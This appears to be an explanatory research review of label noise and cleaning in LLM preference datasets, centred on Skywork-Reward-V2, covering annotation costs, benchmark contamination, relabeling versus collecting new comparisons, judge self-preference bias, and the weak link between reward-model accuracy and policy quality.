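LLM-only curation may have failed partly because of the judges available at the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the judges used early in the project, averaged 70.4 and 70.8 on the seven benchmarks, while Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter reward model averaged 71.2. Labels from these judges could do little to improve a reward model that was already about as accurate.

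A stronger judge, which combined all the language models used during the project, did much better, averaging 86.0. The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8, and the version trained on flipped pairs averaged 88.6. The combined judge beat the flipped-pair version on questions with checkable answers but did worse on the other benchmarks.

LLM-only curation might have added much more than 0.1 points if the combined judge had labeled the data on its own. Skywork could not afford to run the strongest models on so many pairs and left the question for future work. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 2025 result is poor evidence that people are still necessary for objective questions. The case for human guidance is stronger on subjective questions, where the unguided judges agreed with the gold labels least.

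### What the labels cost

Fewer than 20 trained annotators labeled pairs over about nine months, with help from several of the researchers. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset. At the stated prices, these annotations would have cost about $8,000 to $82,000. The true cost was higher because the researchers' own labeling was unpaid.

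The paper's budgeting example assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided LLM label and $0.01 for a second-stage pair. At these prices, $50,000 buys 50,000 human labels and 500,000 guided LLM labels. The example then adds several million second-stage pairs, but the first two items use up the whole budget.

A project with more modest aims could stop much earlier. During training on a cleaned set of 16 million pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, after seeing only 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the set). Those pairs had gone through the same process as the rest, so the small number doesn't mean that the cleaning took little work.

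### The finished models and the policies they trained

The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for that earlier 70-billion-parameter model and 69.1 for Skywork's older model on the same base. Scores also depend on the base model. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged 79.3, which is 6.5 points lower than the one built on Llama-3.1-8B. The highest score in the series is therefore not a good estimate of how another base model would score after training on the same data.

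The team used four Skywork reward models for reinforcement learning to test whether the improvement carries over to policies. The table gives each policy's average on MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench, another set of open-ended tasks.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older reward model, 8 billion parameters | 31.6 | 45.9 |
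| Older reward model, 27 billion parameters | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New reward model, 4 billion parameters | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New reward model, 8 billion parameters | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Developer's official instruction-tuned version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The new 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the older one of the same size by 9.3 points with Llama and 6.4 with Qwen. Even the new 4-billion-parameter model beat the older 27-billion-parameter one. Few studies of cleaned data report gains this large for policies.

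But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, because the older reward models were trained on about 80,000 pairs and the new ones on 26 million, and the training settings also differed. For comparison, nobody has trained a policy with a reward model trained on the same millions of pairs with their original labels. The benchmark results suggest that such a reward model would be little better than the older ones.

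The choice of prompts may also have favored the new models. The team took the reinforcement-learning prompts from its own preference pool, so the new reward models had probably been trained on responses to many of them, and the older ones on far fewer. All four tests use LLM judges, and the team does not report response lengths, so some of the gain could come from longer answers. Each result appears to come from a single run.

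The only direct human test of the finished reward models used an internal set of held-out pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the human judgment 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This supports the benchmark results, though the team that set the labeling standard also supplied the test pairs.

### Overlap with the benchmarks

A dataset drawn from so many public sources could easily contain test questions. Skywork's older 80,000-pair set did, and its second version, the starting point for this project, left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

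For the new dataset, the team removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the opening prompt of any benchmark conversation. It later searched both prompts and responses for shared runs as short as five, had a large language model review the matches, and found no further real overlap. The team allowed no overlap at all in the gold pairs.

These checks are more thorough than most in this field, but they can detect only shared wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrased questions and fragments of solutions can remain after exact matches are removed. The 40 million pairs include a lot of math and code, where the same problem often appears in many forms. Still, overlap alone can't easily explain the gap between original and corrected labels, because both versions contain largely the same prompts.

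A less obvious overlap is that the process favors pairs similar in kind to those in benchmarks. Annotators worked first on objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs when they could not tell which response was better. Language models classified about three quarters of the dataset as objective and a similar share as uncontroversial. Benchmark designers also look for pairs with a clear winner. The Skywork team suspects that this resemblance explains part of the improvement.

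Discarding ambiguous pairs avoids arbitrary labels but leaves open how a model should treat the differences in taste that Zhang and colleagues found in human data. Similarly, the written guidelines make annotators more consistent by telling them which qualities to value, which gives annotators with different priorities less room to express them. The team acknowledges that minority preferences may get lost this way.

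### Gaps in the record

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* dataset is not publicly available. The project page links to the trained models but not to the data, and readers on the paper's discussion page have asked for the data and the pipeline code. Without them, other teams cannot measure the noise rate, inspect the flipped pairs or repeat the central experiment.

During the project, the team also replaced weaker judge models with newer ones and added models that could search the web, so some of the improvement from round to round may come from better judges rather than more human examples. The paper lists GPT-OSS-120B as a judge, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, a month after Skywork published its reward models, so it can't have labeled the data behind them. It is unclear which of the other judges did.

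Some reported scores don't match either. On RM-Bench, the older 8-billion-parameter model scores 64.7 in the paper and 72.1 on the project page, which moves its overall average from 69.1 to 70.2. The new models lead by far more than this, but the discrepancy is a reason not to put much weight on differences of about a point.

### Tests by other teams

No other team appears to have repeated the whole process. The nearest parallel, UltraMix by Djuhera and colleagues, draws on far fewer pairs and uses no new human labels. However, other researchers have tested the released models.

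*RMGAP* (2026) measures how well reward models handle diverse preferences. The Qwen3-8B version was the best of the models that output a single score, choosing the better response in 69.97% of pairs and the best of several responses 49.16% of the time. It was about as accurate as an LLM judge with 235 billion parameters, and its rankings were much more consistent. Its advantage over other reward models therefore holds up on an outside test. Its scores are far below the 93.7% it achieves on RewardBench, as one would expect if the training data and the older benchmarks both favor clear-cut pairs.

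Another team's reinforcement learning results were more mixed. *RLAR* (2026) tested two reward models, SkyLlama and SkyQwen. SkyQwen is probably from the new series, since the older Skywork models were based on Llama and Gemma. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, these rewards helped on LeetCode programming problems but hurt performance on GSM8K, where *RLAR* reports a drop of 31.9 points. A reward model can rank fixed pairs of responses well and still give high scores to bad answers that a policy discovers during training.

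## Relabeling compared with adding new pairs

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs hardly improved Skywork's reward model. Those pairs came with their published labels, so the result is poor evidence on whether relabeling old pairs is better than collecting new responses and labeling them carefully. The new data would cost more but may help more.

### Three uses for the same money

A developer who already has a preference dataset can relabel it, which requires one judgment per pair. Adding unchecked pairs from other public datasets requires almost nothing beyond the extra training time. Collecting a new comparison takes one judgment, and the responses must also be generated.

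*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares relabeling with unchecked pairs. *RLTHF* compares human labels on targeted pairs with human labels on random pairs, all already in the dataset. The estimates of 1 to 5 points of accuracy per doubling come from adding pairs of the same kind with their original labels. None of these results measures the value of a newly collected comparison.

Four other studies measure what new data adds. *Tulu 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) tests the components of a large DPO dataset. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which responses to label. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of responses per prompt, and *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from public forums as training data. The table shows what changed in each case.

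| Study | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, unchecked pairs | Added | Added | As published |
| Wang and colleagues | Added | Forum answers | Forum votes |
| *Tulu 3*, regenerated datasets | Kept | New | New, from GPT-4o |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Kept | New, from 30 models | New, from Qwen3 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Kept | New, from the policy | New, from a reward model |

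Adding data leaves the old errors in place. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 new pairs with 10% noise to 100,000 old ones. By the clean-equivalent formula, the new pairs alone are worth 6,400 clean pairs. If 25% of the old labels are wrong, the combined set is worth 30,600, compared with 25,000 for the old pairs alone. If 45% are wrong, the combined set is worth only 2,900, and the developer would do better to discard the old data. The break-even point is about 41% noise, close to the rate implied for Skywork's public pool. Old errors that follow a pattern do more harm than this example shows.

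### New prompts and new responses

Relabeling is limited to the prompts and responses already in a dataset. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, DPO results improved on several benchmarks as the number of distinct prompts grew, but extra labels on the same material evidently added little. Enlarging UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, by making more pairs from its four responses per prompt, left the average score about the same and slightly lowered three scores, including math.

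But new prompts don't always help. Training on 100,000 prompts that the model had not seen in supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better than training on 100,000 it had seen. However, the best final mixture contained both kinds, and for one source of real user conversations, adding only reused prompts gave a higher average (62.3) than adding both reused and unused prompts (61.6). Synthetic math and code prompts didn't improve the skills they targeted.

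Relabeling also can't supply responses from the policy being trained, since the old responses predate it. In *Tulu 3*, including the policy's own responses raised the average score compared with using only other models' responses. This is probably because the policy's own responses contain the mistakes it makes, whereas labels on other models' responses may concern text it would rarely write.

Old responses also become less useful as models improve. The best *Tulu 3* mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The team suspects that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than it. Even with a corrected label, a pair of weak responses still trains such a model to imitate a weak response.

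The experiment closest to a test of new pairs against an existing dataset kept the prompts of HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref, generated new responses, and had GPT-4o label them. Policies trained on the regenerated datasets were better than those trained on the originals. Both responses and labels changed, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. In another experiment, five language models labeled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and the resulting policies had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. If the choice among capable judges matters this little, new responses probably account for much of the gain from regeneration. The second experiment didn't include the original labels, a comparison that would have settled the question.

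New pairs also have faults. The team generated more than 66,000 pairs whose prompts contained checkable constraints, such as a required format, then used a program to check whether the chosen responses met them. Only about 26,000 of the chosen responses did. The labels may still have been right, because the rejected responses could have been worse, but a developer who pays for new pairs will probably need to clean them too.

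### Choosing which responses to compare

Melikidze and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had 30 open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer each one. A reward model made of 20 small networks on top of a frozen Skywork model then predicted a score $r$ for every response. The standard deviation $s$ of the networks' predictions measures the reward model's uncertainty. A selection rule picked two of each prompt's 30 responses, Qwen3-235B graded them, and the small networks learned from the result before the next batch of 64 prompts.

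Two new rules look for pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the responses $j$ and $k$ with the largest optimistic gap,

$$(r_j + c\,s_j) - (r_k - c\,s_k)$$

where $c$ is 1 or 2. The other rule, DRTS, draws a random score for each response from its plausible range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.

The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column averages GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and a test of instruction-following.

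| Pairs used for training | Policy | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | +3.7 | +29.5 |
| New responses, paired at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two responses predicted to be good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B chosen over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

When pairs were chosen at random, new responses and labels improved policies by only 0.9 points, barely above the 0.8-point threshold for significance, and did not improve reward models. The large policy gains came from choosing pairs with a clear difference between the responses. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, which select such pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs trained better policies than 60,000 random pairs or the original dataset. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset without active selection.

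Half of DRTS's policy gain comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 8.3 points, still about twice the 4.0 from the original data. The reward-model result is less certain. Over five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged +27.7 and +28.2 on RewardBench 2, slightly below the original dataset's +29.5, so their lead in the table may be due to luck or favorable tuning.

Fresh pairs also produced weaker reward models than a dataset already curated for reward modeling. On the prompts from Skywork's 80,000-pair set, the original pairs gave +37.7 on RewardBench 2, compared with +26.2 for DeltaUCB and +32.5 for the best fresh version. Policies again improved more when trained on fresh pairs, with +9.5 for DeltaUCB and +4.4 for the originals.

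Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 reward model scores 83.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-235B with the grading prompts used here. Yet when Melikidze and colleagues labeled responses with the Skywork model in early experiments, the resulting policies were unexpectedly and significantly worse. The paper gives no figures, so the size and cause of the problem are unknown. Anyone choosing a judge for relabeling faces the same risk, and training a small policy on each candidate's labels would be a better test than comparing benchmark scores.

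*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, under a fixed annotation budget, pairs with small predicted gaps worked better than pairs with large ones. But its labels came from a simulated annotator, which may have avoided the mistakes that real judges make on pairs with small gaps.

### More responses per prompt

Xiao and colleagues tested whether generating more responses to each prompt gives better preference pairs. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from four versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. A reward model scored the responses, and DPO used the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The models did not improve steadily with more samples, and the instruction-tuned Llama model got worse.

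To find out why, they took 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side. They then trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings for all four models. For the instruction-tuned Llama, pairing the best response with the worst gave a length-corrected win rate of 43.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Pairing the best with the response nearest μ − 2σ gave 48.1%. If the scores follow a bell curve, that response is roughly the fifth worst of 200, so a small change in the rejected response raised the win rate by five points. Pairs with too small a gap also did badly, with μ + 2σ against μ + σ giving 34.6%.

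Training loss was lowest when the best response was paired with the worst, which Xiao and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst response may be so obviously bad that the policy learns nothing useful from it.

Their practical remedy is to use the best of all samples as the chosen response and the worst of just five as the rejected one. Results then rose with the number of samples for all four models, apart from a small drop for one between 100 and 200. With 400 samples, the instruction-tuned Llama reached a length-corrected win rate of 49.1%, compared with the 48.2% that *SimPO* reports for DPO with five. Generating eighty times as many responses therefore added only about one point, or 2.7 points without the length correction.

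### Millions of forum votes

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and labeled the answer with more net votes in each pair as chosen. Nobody judged the pairs for this purpose, so the study measures the effect of adding unchecked pairs. The study's reward models had 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

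Models of every size got steadily better at detecting deliberately planted flaws, such as factual errors and off-topic answers, as the number of pairs grew. On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests but got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none. No model improved on subjective preferences with more data.

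Part of the reason may be that labels in the subjective tests favor a style that the votes don't. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs where people had preferred the longer answer but on only 57% where they had preferred the shorter one. More data raised the second figure, so the model relied less on length, while some test labels still favored longer answers. But there was no upward trend on HelpSteer2 either, and its labels are less sensitive to style. If forum users value different things from the people who label chat responses, more votes will not close the gap, but new judgments under the right criteria might, whether on old pairs or new ones.

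The source of unchecked pairs mattered as much as their number. With 800,000 pairs from each source, the RewardBench score was 84.4 for Stack Exchange, 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

The votes were also useful as a first stage of training. On a test of misleading responses, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 78.9% when trained only on 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons and 86.6% when trained on the votes first. With 800,000 other comparisons in the second stage, the gain was 2.3 points instead of 7.7. Skywork's unchecked pairs may have helped less because the team mixed dozens of sources with its better labels, whereas Wang and colleagues used one consistent source and trained on the careful labels last. Nobody has tested the two arrangements on the same data.

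### A cost example for HH-RLHF

Yeh and Li paid $350 for GPT-4o to judge HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, or about 0.2 cents per pair. Skywork's human-verified labels cost 10 to 70 cents each, and *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) calculates 67 cents per label from a commercial annotation service's rates. At those prices, having people judge all of HH-RLHF again would cost between $16,000 and $113,000.

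Generating responses can be very cheap. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 600 GPU hours to generate 30 responses to each of some 61,000 prompts. At $4.10 per GPU hour, the cloud price *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* gives for an older chip, that comes to 0.13 cents per response, or 4 cents per prompt.

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and a human label costs 40 cents. Assume that people are wrong on 10% of pairs and GPT-4o on 25%, about its error rate on this dataset in *RLTHF*, and that all errors are independent. Checking every pair with GPT-4o costs $350, which leaves enough for about 24,000 human labels. The table shows the clean-equivalent size of the resulting dataset for three starting noise rates. It also shows results for new comparisons when a pair of responses costs 1 cent and when it costs $1. The higher price might apply if each response came from a long task by an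 AI agent.

| Use of the money | 10% noise | 25% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| GPT-4o check, drop contradicted pairs ($350 in total) | 97,000 | 64,000 | 36,000 |
| GPT-4o check, people relabel 24,000 contradicted pairs, keep the rest | 115,000 | 62,000 | 22,000 |
| The same, but drop the rest of the contradicted pairs | 112,000 | 80,000 | 51,000 |
| Fresh comparisons only, responses at 1 cent | 119,000 | 54,000 | 14,000 |
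| Fresh comparisons only, responses at $1 | 107,000 | 44,000 | 9,000 |
| Drop contradicted pairs, then fresh comparisons at 1 cent | 112,000 | 79,000 | 50,000 |
| Drop contradicted pairs, then fresh comparisons at $1 | 101,000 | 69,000 | 40,000 |

With 10% noise and cheap responses, the developer does better to leave the old data unchanged and buy new comparisons. If responses cost $1, relabeling the contradicted pairs is better. At 25% or 40% noise, the first $350 produces most of the gain, and new comparisons without any cleaning are a poor use of the other $9,650.

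Once the contradicted pairs are gone, relabeling one of them and adding a fresh comparison have almost the same effect, because each adds one pair with a careful label. If a label costs $h$ and the responses cost $g$, the fresh comparison is the better buy when it teaches the model more than

$$\frac{h+g}{h}$$

times as much as the relabeled pair. With human labels at 40 cents, that ratio is about 1.01 for two responses and 1.10 for a choice among 30. Even a small advantage from newer prompts and responses would justify the cost. With GPT-4o labels, the ratio is 2.2 for two responses and 19 for 30, so generation becomes the main expense and relabeling looks much better. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives similar advice for fresh comparisons: generate more candidates for each label when people do the labeling, and fewer when labels are cheap.

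The gains from relabeling are also limited. If human labels cost only 10 cents each, about $6,000 would cover relabeling every pair whose label GPT-4o contradicts at 25% noise. After that, nearly all further improvement has to come from new data.

By the same arithmetic, adding another 160,800 unchecked pairs at 25% noise would raise the dataset's effective size to 80,000 pairs with no spending on labels. Skywork's experience is a good reason not to rely on that gain.

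### The missing comparison at equal cost

No published study appears to compare relabeling with collecting new comparisons at the same cost or with the same number of labels. Some come close. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, which assigns each comparison in a given set to people or to a model, but doesn't weigh those comparisons against new responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats extra responses as cheap and chooses which new pairs deserve a human label. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a fixed budget between true outcomes and preferences over AI outputs.

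A direct test could build four versions of HH-RLHF on the same budget. One would relabel random old pairs, another would relabel suspect ones, a third would collect new responses to the old prompts, and a fourth would collect responses to new prompts. Two cheaper versions, one with unchecked pairs and one with contradicted pairs dropped, would serve as controls. The same annotators should supply all the new labels, and every model should train for the same number of steps, with several runs per version. Repeating the test after flipping extra labels would show at what noise rate the best choice changes. A subset with verified labels, which Yeh and Li recommend for future benchmarks, would also show how many errors each form of relabeling corrected.

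## How far the measured gains can be trusted

A gain from cleaning is a difference between two scores, so flaws in the scoring can hide a real improvement or create a false one. The most common measure is accuracy on held-out pairs, which contain the same kind of wrong labels that cleaning is meant to fix.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose a reward model ranks a share $a$ of the test pairs correctly, and a share η of the test labels is wrong. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

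$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta = \eta + a(1-2\eta)$$

With 20% of the test labels wrong, an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 90% is measured as a rise from 68% to 74%, and a perfect model scores only 80%. At 25% noise, which is plausible for HH-RLHF, the real gain is twice the measured gain. Noise also makes gains harder to tell from chance. At 20% noise, researchers need about 2,800 unverified test pairs to detect the same difference between two models that they could detect with 1,000 verified pairs.

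The formula assumes random errors, but as Pan and colleagues point out, annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose 60% of the test pairs are clear and perfectly labeled, while the other 40% are close calls with labels no better than coin flips. The noise rate is again 20%. A model that gets every clear pair right and guesses on the rest has a true accuracy of 80% and scores 80% against these labels. If it improves to 75% on the close pairs, its true accuracy rises to 90%, but it still scores 80%.

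Label errors that follow a pattern can reverse the result. Suppose 20% of the test labels are wrong, and half of those favor a padded response over a better short one. A model that is right on 90% of pairs and errs at random scores 74% against these labels. A second model that repeats all the padding errors but otherwise does equally well is right on only 81% of pairs, yet scores 83%. If cleaning turned the second model into the first, a real nine-point gain would look like a nine-point loss. Something similar may have happened on HH-RLHF, where the ordinary reward model of Wang and colleagues had the highest peak accuracy on the original test labels but not on the two sets cleaned with GPT-4.

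Cleaning the test set with the same judge that relabeled the training data can overstate the measured gain. If that judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, a model that copies it perfectly scores 100%, while a model that is always right scores 90%. The test labels need to be checked by people or by an unrelated judge.

Even with good test labels, accuracy responds weakly to changes in the training labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) corrupted up to half of the training labels for two reward models and repeated each run with three to five random seeds. With 10% corrupted, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, although the model's preference flipped on 11% of pairs. Nearly as many rankings must therefore have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A cleaning method that corrects a tenth of the labels could likewise change a model's behavior noticeably and still raise accuracy by less than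 a point.

### When the labeler also grades

Grading is circular when the model that relabels the data, or a closely related model, also judges the retrained model. If the relabeling model and the judge both rate answers with bulleted lists higher, the retrained model learns to write more lists and its score rises, whether or not people would see an improvement.

Gains are most doubtful when a study relabels with an LLM judge and reports win rates from the same model family. Gains from filtering with reward models are also doubtful if the grader learned from the same data, as partly happened in PrefCleanBench. Self-cleaning studies have the same problem when they test on labels that their own models corrected. Gao and colleagues used one gold model for both labels and grades, which is a reasonable way to measure the harm from flipped labels but can't show what people would prefer.

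Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured the size of this bias. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For two judges A and B, the leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

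where $w_{AA}$ is the win rate that judge A gives its own student, and $\bar w_A$ is the average of the win rates that both judges give that student. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, the score is 20%.

The table shows results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
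|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labeled pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to relabeling. A score of 5.2% means a judge gives the student trained on its labels a win rate of about 52.6%, while the other judge gives it 47.4%. A gain of two or three points could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge. This estimate is rough because it comes from one pair of judges and one student model. Showing the student a few examples in its prompt instead of training it gave a score of −2.7%, so chance alone may move the score by a few points. The bias also depends on the judges. When the judges had written the responses, GPT-4o and Llama showed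 almost no leakage (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students).

Much of the bias seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic habits, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as math. The judges could barely identify their own students' responses, so recognition probably doesn't explain the bias.

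The team also checked GPT-4 against human labels on pairs where one response came from a model related to GPT-4. The gap between errors in favor of the related model and errors against it was 17.8 points. The gap was 18.3 points with a prompt intended to reduce the bias, but calibrating GPT-4 on a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

A judge may also prefer responses from its own model family because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient toward their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether a judge's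 preference for its family persists after accounting for how predictable each response is to the judge.

Using an unrelated judge is the easiest way to guard against inflated gains. When Cho and colleagues switched judges, the policy's margin above a 50% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 shrank by roughly 40%. Djuhera and colleagues' gains on math and code are more convincing than a win-rate gain of similar size, because those answers can be checked without a judge. For tone and harmlessness, human raters remain the best check.

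### Overlap between Skywork's 80K dataset and RewardBench

RewardBench avoids most label noise because people checked its pairs, but a score on it is hard to interpret if the training data contains its prompts. In September 2024, Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs selected from public datasets, and a reward model trained on them took first place on RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, who leads RewardBench, then reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination* that 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts shared a run of at least seven words with a prompt in the training data. Nearly four fifths of those 673 were math or programming questions.

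The overlap seems to have been accidental. It came mainly from Magpie Ultra, a dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it write the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced. Some of RewardBench's prompts came from popular training sets.

Version 0.2 of the dataset leaves out 4,957 overlapping pairs, according to Skywork's model card. The card also lists the RewardBench scores of reward models trained on each version.

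| Reward model | Original dataset | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Scores rose after the removal, whereas removing contamination would normally lower them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, suspect that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's standards. The new runs also used a validation set to decide when to stop training, which may explain part of the half-point gain. Lambert's rule compares only prompts, and a matching prompt directly helps a reward model only if the responses and the label are similar too. Version 0.2 still had 445 matching prompts, and removing them made almost no difference.

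Skywork then inspected the dataset by hand, filtered it with several language models and kept 66,000 pairs. RewardBench scores rose to 94.9 for the smaller model and 96.3 for the larger one, about two points above version 0.2. The team did not release these models, partly because it couldn't tell whether they were better or only fitted the benchmark more closely. Anyone who develops a cleaning method while tracking a single benchmark has the same problem.

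The overlap extends beyond Skywork. Liu and colleagues found 15,349 matching prompts in a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs and 2,394 in the Nectar dataset.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for overfitting that word matching misses by testing the later Skywork-Reward-V2 models on edited versions of 154 knowledge questions from the benchmark JudgeBench. Each question ends by asking for the answer letter five times. Wang, lead author on the competing HelpSteer datasets, deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that should not affect which response is correct.

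The main 8-billion-parameter model fell from 74.7% to 70.1%, and the version also trained on 14 million flipped pairs fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. The second model went from 5.8 points ahead to 3.2 points behind, so on these questions the apparent benefit of the flipped pairs depended on a formatting habit. The sample is small, but the second model's drop amounts to 21 questions, while the four other Skywork models tested lost between 7 and 9 each. Wang considers contamination possible but not proven, and nobody outside Skywork can confirm it or rule it out without the training data.

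### From reward-model accuracy to policy quality

Most developers want a better reward model in order to train a better policy. Several studies have tested whether higher accuracy leads to one.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked it against human votes. Nine reward models scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the pairs that reward model selected. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes.

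Accuracy on earlier Arena votes was the best predictor of a policy's success, with a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.95. This measure also had an advantage, because the same kind of voter supplied the test labels and the final grades. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model led RewardBench at the time, yet the policy trained with it scored 1173, slightly below the starting model's 1178. The best policy scored 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the starting model.

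Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy was a better guide to how well it selected responses than to how well it trained a policy. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model, their average results on math, code, knowledge and other tasks correlated at 0.87 with benchmark accuracy. The researchers also trained policies with 17 reward models by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave about equally good ones. A cleaning method could thus raise a reward model's accuracy by ten points without improving the policy.

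Policies performed much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even if it scored well on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. The advice also applies to cleaning studies, since a dataset that improves one reward model still needs testing with the base model and prompts a developer intends to use.

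The two uses differ because reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, including responses unlike any in the test. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives an example from control tasks. A reward learned from partly mislabeled preferences was closer to the true reward than one learned from correct labels in the situations used to train the rewards, but further from it in the situations the policies later reached.

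Studies from 2026 find an equally weak link in reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with 13 reward models, three times each, and graded them with a separate gold reward model. The correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The pattern was similar with another gold model and with a GPT judge.

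Their theory explains why some ranking errors do little damage. A policy rarely learns from responses it almost never generates, and it moves away from responses that score below its current average, whatever their order. Some errors even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre but much more likely one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Training on the true rewards first pushes the policy toward the mediocre response, where it can stall for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives that response −1 as well, the policy moves straight toward the best one. By the same reasoning, correcting a label matters most for responses that the policy is likely to generate and the reward model scores highly.

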